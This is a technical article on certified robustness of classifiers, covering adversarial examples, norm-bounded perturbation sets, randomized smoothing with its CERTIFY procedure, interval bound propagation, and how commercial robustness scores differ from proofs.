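# Certified robustness of classifiers and commercial assurance tools such as Cortex Certifai

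## What a robustness certificate states

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "panda" or "gibbon", or loan applications into "will repay" or "will default". Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove, for a given classifier and input, that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the answer. The need for such proofs became clear in the 2010s, when researchers found that changes too slight for a person to see could alter the answers of neural networks with excellent test results. Cortex Certifai, a commercial product, gives companies a robustness score for their own models. It searches for input changes that flip a model's answer and computes the score from the distances it finds. The search may miss a smaller change that also flips the answer, so these distances do not guarantee, as a proof does,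 that the answer stays the same for all smaller changes.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph of a panda by 0.007 on the scale that the image classifier GoogLeNet uses, which is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the classifier labelled the changed image "gibbon".

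For each pixel, the researchers computed whether a higher or a lower value would raise the network's error, and moved the pixel that way. They explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum moves by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still moves by only ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, so a model can pass a noise test and still fail against this attack. One of their test models, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images whose pixels the attack had moved by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read such digits easily.

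Credit models have the same weakness, and loan applicants have a motive to exploit it. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tests models trained on nearly 400,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club by altering test applications so that bad loans look good. The attack could change only what an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as annual income or the ratio of debt to income, and each change was capped at 0.1 on fields rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A logistic regression's ROC AUC, the chance that the model ranks a repaid loan above a defaulted one, fell from 0.904 to 0.862, and the number of predicted defaults fell from about 17,232 to 15,947. The loss was moderate partly because the attack was limited to certain fields. In a preliminary test with every field open to attack, the same step size lowered the AUC to between 0.74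 and 0.78.

### Norms and the perturbation set

"Slightly" has to become a number before anybody can prove anything about it. Write the change as a list δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), with one entry per pixel or field. A norm measures the size of such a list, and three norms are in common use:

- ℓ1: |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, the sum of the absolute changes
- ℓ2: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the Euclidean length
- ℓ∞: the largest single |δᵢ|

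The perturbation set is the set of input changes that a robustness claim covers, usually all changes with norm up to some radius ε. The size of a change depends on the norm used. The change (0.05, −0.15), for instance, has size 0.2 in ℓ1, 0.158 in ℓ2 and 0.15 in ℓ∞. For a model with two inputs, *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, draws the ℓ1 set as a diamond around the original point, the ℓ2 set as a circle and the ℓ∞ set as a square.

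The ℓ∞ norm suits digital images because image files round every pixel value, and a classifier should ignore differences smaller than the rounding step. An ℓ2 radius is harder to picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is large enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

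With customer data, the units matter as much as the norm. Raw incomes in the Lending Club data run from 0 to about 8.7 million dollars. If that range were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 would be worth about 870,000 dollars, a change any lender would notice. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before rescaling, so their actual step was presumably smaller, but a reader needs to know the scaling to interpret it. Categorical fields such as home ownership cannot change by small amounts. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) handles them by combining an ℓ2 radius for the numeric fields with a limit on how many categorical fields may change. In its test on census-income data, over 30% of cases had a certificate at a radius of 1.9 when no categorical field could change, but no certificate extended beyond 0.75 when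 two could.

Some changes that matter on the road are large in every norm. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports driving two production cars past altered signs. The cars' displays showed a false reading in 97% of runs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial sign readers and found that some attacks always worked against certain functions, but that the overall success rate was much lower than academic tests had suggested. A certificate for a small ℓ∞ radius does not cover these attacks, because the altered sign lies far outside the perturbation set.

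### The minimum distortion and its two bounds

Write F(x) for the class that the classifier gives to input x. The minimum distortion is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different class:

r*(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : F(x′) ≠ F(x) }

The symbol inf, for infimum, is the greatest number that none of these distances falls below, which in practice is the shortest of them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this definition and stress that the new class only has to be different; it doesn't have to be wrong. If the classifier was already wrong about x, r* may be the distance to an input that it classifies correctly.

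Nobody can simply read r* off a large network. A proof approaches it from below. Suppose an engineer proves that the class stays the same for every change of size up to r. Then no flip lies within r, so r is at most r*, and r is a certified radius. An attack approaches r* from above. Suppose it finds one input at distance d with a different class. Then the nearest such input lies at distance d or less. Together:

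certified radius ≤ r* ≤ distance of any successful attack

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) observes that any attack method can supply an upper bound. A lower bound is hard to obtain because it has to rule out every change in the perturbation set, but for the same reason it holds even against attack methods that nobody has invented yet. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) points out that it also holds against noise and sensor failure, provided that the resulting change stays within the radius.

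The upper bound an attack gives depends on how well the attack searches. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured GoogLeNet's robustness with two attacks. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, using one step size for all images that was large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, changed images by an average of 4.7% of their ℓ2 norm. DeepFool, which takes several steps towards the class boundary and corrects its direction along the way, needed an average change of 0.19%. The first figure therefore overstates GoogLeNet's robustness by a factor of about 25, and possibly more, because 0.19% is also only an upper bound.

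A failed attack does not establish a bound. Cohen and colleagues write that it shows at most that a specific attack found no adversarial example. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good on that evidence.

The gap between the two bounds depends on the network as well as the tools. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared them on ten handwritten digits. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the distance at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the proven radius. For networks trained to make robustness easier to prove, it was less than 1.5 times the radius.

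Many verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, return only a yes or no for a single radius. The certified radius is then found by running the verifier at several radii and keeping the largest that passes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tests radii of 0 to 10, then 12, 14 and 16 steps of 1/255, so an image whose true limit was 11.9 steps would get a certified radius of at most 10 steps.

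### Sound and complete methods

A verifier usually works on the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. If the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is positive, the prediction cannot change within that set. A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it either proves each claim or determines that a counterexample exists. Some methods are sound only with a stated probability. Li and colleagues allow for this in their definition and give 99.9% as an example.

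Most methods that run fast enough for large networks are sound but incomplete. They compute a pessimistic estimate of the smallest margin. If the estimate is negative, either a counterexample exists or the estimate was too pessimistic, so an input that is not certified may still be robust.

Completeness is computationally hard to achieve. Li and colleagues report that exact verification is NP-complete, so no fast general algorithm for it is known. Approximation is also hard, because unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

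The rules of the annual competition for verifiers reflect the importance of soundness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2025 round a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to produce its counterexample. The organisers ran that input through the network, and if it violated the property, the other tool's proof was wrong.

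### Certified accuracy

A certified radius applies to one input, so researchers summarize a whole model by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier certifies at a given radius. The measure includes correctness because a model that gives every input the same class is useless but has an infinite certified radius everywhere.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report results in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They trained a "student" network to imitate a more accurate "teacher" while staying easy to verify. For comparison, they trained another student to imitate a robust teacher on unaltered images only.

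| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Still correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Its teacher, trained on adversarial examples | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student trained on unaltered images only | 81.32% | 0.52% | not reported |

For the first student, the true share of robust answers lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, a range of less than one percentage point. For the teacher, it lies anywhere between about 0% and 41.99%. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two, but the verifier could not determine whether its answers were robust for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The last network has the highest ordinary accuracy of the three but almost no robustness, and its certified accuracy cannot exceed 0.52% with any verifier.

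Certified accuracy thus depends on both the network and the verifier. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) certified 22% of a sample of handwritten digits with one verifier. On the same network and at the same radius, they certified 36% by first running a verifier that needs less computation and sending only the unsettled digits to the more demanding one. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the sample could be robust, so 12% remained undetermined.

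### A linear classifier and a two-unit network

For linear classifiers no gap remains, because r* has a formula. Such a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and picks the class by the sign of f. A change δ moves f by w·δ. Among all changes of Euclidean length r, the one that runs straight along w towards the boundary moves f the most, by r‖w‖₂. The sign can flip once that product equals |w·x + b|, so in ℓ2

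r* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

For the other norms, only the denominator changes. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every input by r at once, which can shift f by r times the sum of the absolute weights, so the denominator is ‖w‖₁. An ℓ1 attacker shifts f most by changing only the input with the largest absolute weight, so the denominator is ‖w‖∞. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule that the denominator for an ℓp distance is ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

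Neural networks are not linear, but a common kind is linear in pieces. Its units apply the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two inputs and two such units is small enough to work out by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The class is A if f is positive and B otherwise. At x = (1, 0.5) the first unit gives 1.5 and the second 0.5, so f = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the class is A. Both units are active there, meaning that both sums in brackets are positive. While they stay active, f = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂, so the weights are (−1, 3) and the formulas for a linear classifier give the distances.

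| Norm | Calculation | Minimum distortion | Nearest input in class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 / 4 | 0.125 | (1.125, 0.375) |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 / √10 | 0.158 | (1.05, 0.35) |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 / 3 | 0.167 | (1, 0.333) |

The sums in brackets start at 1.5 and 0.5, and no change within the three distances moves either of them by more than 0.25, so both units stay on. The values are therefore exact for the network rather than local estimates, and a sound verifier can return at most 0.125 in ℓ∞. If it returns less, the gap comes from its approximations.

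A search errs in the other direction, by overestimating the minimum distortion. If it tries only changes to x₁, it finds its first flip at x₁ = 1.5, a change of 0.5 in every norm. This is an upper bound, but it is four times the true ℓ∞ distance. If an applicant could alter only x₁, however, 0.5 would be the exact minimum distortion for that smaller perturbation set.

### Three uses of the word "certified"

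Cullen and colleagues argue that the word "certified" misleads because people take it to mean an absolute gain in security, and a company that trusts it may see no need for other precautions. Outside the research literature, the word also covers things that are not proofs. A mathematical certificate about a model comes from whoever runs the verifier, usually a researcher or an engineer, and it is false if any input inside the perturbation set gets a different answer. A robustness score such as Certifai's comes from a vendor's tool. If it is read as the distance to the nearest input that changes the model's answer, it is false whenever a closer one exists than the search found. A conformity certificate comes from a certification body, which declares that a product or an organisation meets a standard. It is false if the standard's requirements are not met, even if no one ever finds an adversarial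 example.

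## Computing a certified radius by adding random noise

Exact verification is too slow for a large image network, so Cohen and colleagues replace the network with a classifier that is easier to prove things about. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common class. It only requires sending inputs to the network and reading its outputs (black-box access), so it works for a network of any size or design.

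### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the original classifier, which the literature calls the base classifier. Let η be Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every pixel or field from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest

A small change δ to x hardly affects this vote, because the noisy copies of x and of x + δ cover almost the same region. When f classifies alone, an attacker can exploit a tiny pocket of wrong answers next to x. Noisy copies rarely land in such a pocket, so those wrong answers get few votes in g. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise at σ = 0.5 makes a photograph look heavily speckled.

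Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind in 2018, under the name PixelDP. They used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how far one person's record can influence a published statistic. Bai Li and colleagues soon proved a larger radius with tools from information theory. Cohen and colleagues showed that both bounds were loose, meaning that the smoothed classifier is always more robust than they guarantee. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues note that in all these proofs, the winner of the vote stays the same as long as the noise around x and the noise around x + δ are similar enough, and a clearer win allows a larger difference. For Gaussian noise, the difference is ‖δ‖₂/σ.

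### The radius and its proof

Write p_A for the share of noisy copies that f puts in the winning class A, and p_B for the share of the runner-up. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns A for every change with Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The radius grows with the noise level and with the lead of the winning class. It is still valid if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B.

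With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof of this case takes four steps.

1. Fix a change δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if f puts more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ in class A.
2. All that anyone knows about f is its vote share p_A around x. So consider every classifier with that share, and look for the one that gives A the fewest votes around x + δ.
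3. That worst classifier is linear. Compare how often noise around x + δ produces a given point with how often noise around x does. The ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ. To collect a share p_A around x while collecting as little as possible around x + δ, a classifier should therefore assign A to the points lying furthest back against δ, up to a flat boundary. Noise along any one direction is an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary has to lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x.
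4. Moving the centre of the noise by δ brings it closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖₂. The share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Step 3 is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

If f(x) = −x₁ + 3x₂ everywhere, the input from the example at the end of the previous section lies 0.158 from the boundary in ℓ2. With σ = 0.1, about 94.3% of its noisy copies stay on the original side, so the certified radius is 0.1 · Φ⁻¹(0.943), which is also 0.158. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every two-class linear model, smoothing doesn't change the model's answers and the certified radius equals the minimum distortion.

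### Why the bound is tight

The bound is tight, meaning that nobody can improve it without more information. For any change longer than R, the worst-case classifier of step 3 has exactly the observed vote shares and gives a different answer at the changed input. A method that uses only vote shares can't rule that classifier out, so it can't certify a larger radius. For Gaussian noise, the set of changes that can be certified as harmless from the vote shares alone is exactly a ball in ℓ2.

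Looser bounds certify a substantially smaller radius. Rosenfeld and colleagues list a generic guarantee that works for any noise distribution. For Gaussian noise with p_A = 0.99, it gives a radius of 1.80σ, compared with 2.33σ from the tight formula.

Even though the bound is tight, an attack just outside R may fail. A real network is rarely the worst-case classifier, so the minimum distortion of its smoothed version may be considerably larger than R. Proving this would require knowing more about the network than its votes.

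### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to predict a class and another to certify that prediction.

PREDICT runs n noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and counts the votes for the two most frequent classes. If a fair coin could plausibly have produced that split, PREDICT abstains. Otherwise, it returns the leading class. With 100 copies split between two classes and an error probability α of 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

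CERTIFY needs two rounds of sampling:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and note the most frequent class. This is the guess for A.
2. Draw a large number n of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count how many fall in the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count. The bound comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. It is the smallest p_A that the count does not rule out at confidence 1 − α.
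4. If the bound is above one half, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY guesses the top class in a separate first round because the confidence bound is valid only for a class chosen before the count. If it used the same samples to choose the class and estimate its share, a class overrepresented by chance would get an inflated estimate. A wrong guess in the first round does little harm, since that class usually fails to reach one half in the second round and CERTIFY abstains.

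In step 4, the procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to a single class. The resulting radius is valid but sometimes smaller than necessary. If the top class has 80% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 1.06σ and the shortened one gives 0.84σ.

Because CERTIFY relies on random sampling, each run has a probability of at most α of returning a radius within which g is not constant. This guarantee no longer holds if an engineer runs it ten times on the same input and keeps the largest radius. The noise also has to be fresh, so that an attacker can't choose an input to suit it.

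Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. A service that certified a million inputs a day at α = 0.001 could indeed expect up to 1,000 false certificates a day. The claim about samples is weaker, as the arithmetic in the next example shows.

### A worked example and the sampling cap

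Take σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and n = 100,000. The result depends on how many of the noisy copies fall in the guessed class:

| Copies in the guessed class | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 50,400 | 0.499 | abstains |

If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.16, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius in the second row only slightly. With only 1,000 copies, of which 990 agreed, the radius would fall to about 0.99.

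The first row is the highest radius that this set-up can ever return. Even if f gives the same class everywhere, so that the true radius is infinite, a finite sample can't prove that p_A = 1. If the true share were p, the chance of n agreeing votes would be pⁿ. The lower bound is the p at which this chance equals α, which is α^(1/n), and the cap on the radius is therefore

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For 100,000 samples, this comes to about 3.8σ. It rises very slowly with n: a cap of 5σ would need some 24 million samples.

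The formula can also be used to answer the objection about α. If α is reduced from 0.001 to 0.000001 and the number of samples is doubled, α^(1/n) stays the same, and so does the cap. Without extra samples, the radius in the second row shrinks only from 1.145 to about 1.135. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on photographs hardly depended on α. But no choice of α makes the probability of error zero, so a user who requires an absolute proof has to use another method.

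Published results show this cap. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certifies CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 samples each, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25, the cap is about 0.8, and certified accuracy is 35.3% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0. With σ = 0.5, the cap is about 1.6, and certified accuracy is 11.2% at 1.5 and zero at 1.75. The zeros occur because the sample is too small to certify a larger radius, not because the images suddenly become fragile at those distances.

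### Results on ImageNet

In 2019, no other certified method could handle full-size images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues trained a standard 50-layer network on noisy photographs and smoothed it. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card.

The main obstacle was the base classifier. A network trained on clean photographs performs badly on noisy ones, and one trained on noisy photographs loses accuracy. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the denoiser and the classifier together can serve as the base classifier. A poor denoiser lowers the vote shares and hence the radius, but it can't make the certificate false.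 With denoisers trained for the purpose, this approach reached only 33% at a radius of 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead. Such a model generates pictures by removing noise in steps, starting from pure noise, so it has already learned to denoise at every noise level. Its training images have the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. To match this form, the researchers find the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiply the noisy photograph by √a and pass it to the model. They found that a single denoising pass worked better for classification than the usual long sequence. They argue that every further pass adds a little fresh noise and can only destroy information about the original.

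The method used the diffusion model and the classifier without retraining either. It raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71.1%, from 57% for the best earlier method, and reached 54.3% at a radius of 1.0. Part of the gain came from using a classifier trained on additional data. At a radius of 3.0, the method reached 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained models.

Certifying a large radius requires strong noise, which may cause a denoiser to add an object of the wrong class, an error Carlini and colleagues call hallucination. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, retrained the classifier on denoised images but left out those it no longer assigned to the original class. They adjusted 1% of its parameters and raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4%.

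Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, took nearly the opposite approach. They searched for noise that leads the denoiser to produce especially misleading images and trained the classifier on exactly those. Their figures are higher at every radius in this table:

| Source | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
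|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 74% in the last row comes from only 100 photographs, so it has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way and does not establish an advance over 71.1%. The gains at larger radii are more convincing, partly because Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the earlier method with the same classifier. With that classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images, the earlier method certified 22% at radius 3.0, compared with 29% for their own method.

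Each row also combines several models, since researchers usually report the best noise level for each radius, but a deployed system has to use one. In the ImageNet tests of Sun and colleagues, a diffusion-denoised classifier with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 0% at 2.0, while with σ = 1.0 it had 47.8% and 24.0%. They added a second network that picks a noise level for each image. The proof fails if the noise level can change between an image and its altered version, so they smooth the second network too, certify its choice and keep the smaller of the two radii. The combined system had a certified accuracy of 60.6% at 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. It covers a wider range of radii than σ = 0.5 alone but does slightly worse at the smaller ones.

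For comparison, the deterministic method of Hu and colleagues, which involves no sampling error, reached 22.4% at radius 1.0 in January 2026.

### Why the method suits ℓ2 and not ℓ∞

Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the certified region is a ball. An ℓ∞ claim covers a cube, in which every pixel value may change by up to c at once. If all d values change by c, the Euclidean length of the change is c√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, and because the bound is tight, there is no way to certify a larger ℓ∞ radius from the same votes.

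A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. If values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore allows every value to change by 0.0026 at once, or about 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Covering the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 that is common in research would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the cap then requires σ to be at least 3.2, while the ImageNet experiments above stop at σ = 1.0.

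Replacing the Gaussian with some other noise doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of the d pixel values gets independent noise with standard deviation s, from any distribution. The average of the values then has a standard deviation of only s/√d, because the individual errors tend to cancel. An attacker who raises every value by c also raises the average by c. Suppose too that the base classifier uses only average brightness, with its threshold halfway between the averages of the original image x and the brightened image. Once c is many times s/√d, this classifier gives one class to nearly all noisy copies of x and another to nearly all noisy copies of the brightened image. A certificate based on vote shares has to allow for such a classifier, so it can't cover a change that large.

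Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved a general form of this limit in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. For a wide class of independent noise distributions, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found a similar limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* for certificates that use only the vote shares.

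This limitation can be partly avoided, because these results hold the noise level fixed as d grows, and larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that a 224 × 224 photograph is still recognisable at a noise level that ruins a 56 × 56 version, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. If σ could grow with √d, the ℓ∞ radius would stay constant, but it would still be small for the images and noise levels in published tests.

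The barrier matters much less for customer data. A credit model with ten numeric fields has √d = 3.2, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 covers a simultaneous shift of about 0.09 in every field. Smoothing can protect more than the model's input. Rosenfeld and colleagues randomize the training labels and certify that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker had flipped a certain number of them. For their linear models, they replace sampling with a formula, so their certificate has no error probability.

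### The cost of certifying each input

According to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), certifying the 50,000 images of a full ImageNet test set would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics card, at 110 seconds per image. Cullen and colleagues note that several machines can share the work, because the noisy copies don't depend on one another. Sharing the work shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

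Much of the research in 2026 is on avoiding the sampling. Park and colleagues train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict from a single pass over the clean image what share of the noisy votes the winning class would get. They compare its predictions with real votes on held-out images to work out how much to subtract so that it rarely overestimates, then compute the radius from the reduced share. On their benchmarks, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of full sampling. After about 100,000 queries, the method has saved as much computation as preparing the surrogate required.

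In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace only the certification step with a test on a single noisy copy of the image, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% have a flipped answer and still pass the test. Their version of ordinary smoothing, with full sampling, uses 2,000 runs per image, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. At a small radius of 0.14, the single-copy test approved 56% of ImageNet images, against 70% for full sampling. Sending the rejected images on to full sampling raised the share to 72%, but also raised the average number of runs to 829.

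The two faster methods give a weaker guarantee than CERTIFY. With CERTIFY, the error probability holds for each input separately, including one that an attacker has picked. The faster methods guarantee only a low error rate across many inputs from the same source as the held-out images, so their errors may be concentrated on one group of customers or one kind of image.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. The method passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself. The resulting radius is guaranteed for the network only if the method also bounds the error of the approximation.

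### What a company has to deploy

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f may be far more fragile. Suppose f gives a wrong answer in a region 0.001 away from x that is so small that none of 100,000 noisy copies lands in it. CERTIFY then returns the full radius of 1.91 for g, while the minimum distortion of f is at most 0.001. A company that runs CERTIFY on f but still serves f's answers has no certificate for the answers its customers receive.

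To benefit from the proof, the company has to return the vote over noisy copies as its prediction. This takes less computation than certification because PREDICT needs far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.25. Each prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from 88.6% to at most 82.8% for the classifier that Carlini and colleagues used.

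An attacker can also try to cause abstentions by moving an input almost to the edge of the certified radius, which may bring the vote close to a tie and make PREDICT abstain most of the time. The proof rules out a different answer from g within the radius, but a loan system or a car still needs a rule for what to do when PREDICT abstains. The proof also does not establish that the certified answer was correct.

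A fast surrogate reintroduces the original difficulty. In the system of Park and colleagues, the certificate guarantees that g is constant around x, but customers receive the surrogate's answer. For ordinary inputs, a positive radius implies with high probability that the surrogate and g agree. An input altered by an attacker no longer comes from the distribution used to calibrate the surrogate, so the surrogate is not guaranteed to agree with g, even though g still gives the certified class.

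## Computing a certified radius by bounding each layer

Bounding methods start from the whole perturbation set, work out layer by layer which values the units could take, and check whether the margin could fall to zero. They certify the network that a company already runs, without sampling, whereas a smoothing certificate covers the vote over noisy copies of the input and has a small probability of error. Bounding methods need the network's weights, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot use them.

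### Interval bound propagation

The simplest bounding method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2018. It stores a lower and an upper limit for every unit. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out the calculation:

1. Describe each incoming value by a centre and a half-width. For an ℓ∞ claim, the half-width of every input is ε.
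2. Multiply the centres by the layer's weights and add its constants to get the new centres. Multiply the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights to get the new half-widths.
3. Apply ReLU to both ends of each interval. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the two results limit the unit's output.
4. Repeat for the next layer.

The two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at x = (1, 0.5) needs only one round. The first sum, x₁ + x₂, lies between 1.5 − 2ε and 1.5 + 2ε. The second, x₁ − x₂, lies between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε. Up to ε = 0.25 neither can become negative, so ReLU changes nothing. The output is lowest when the first unit is at its lower limit and the second at its upper limit:

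f ≥ (1.5 − 2ε) − 2(0.5 + 2ε) = 0.5 − 6ε

This is positive for every ε below 0.083, so IBP certifies a radius of 0.083. The exact minimum distortion is 0.125, which makes the certified radius a third too small.

The loss arises because the two units share their inputs, which the intervals don't record. An attacker would have to lower x₁ to push the first unit to its lower limit and raise x₁ to push the second to its upper limit, and no single input does both. In the real network, the two effects of x₁ partly cancel, so moving x₁ by ε can lower f by only ε, but IBP adds the effects and allows for 3ε. For x₂, both effects point the same way, so IBP's 3ε is correct.

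Each further layer can add this kind of error, and Melis and colleagues note that the total error grows with depth. The advantage of IBP is that it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. With more than two classes, the verifier separately bounds the gap between the predicted class and each other class, and every gap must stay positive.

### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep track of shared inputs by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) did this with CROWN, a method presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN encloses each unit between two straight lines, then combines the lines into one linear function of the input that never exceeds the network's output.

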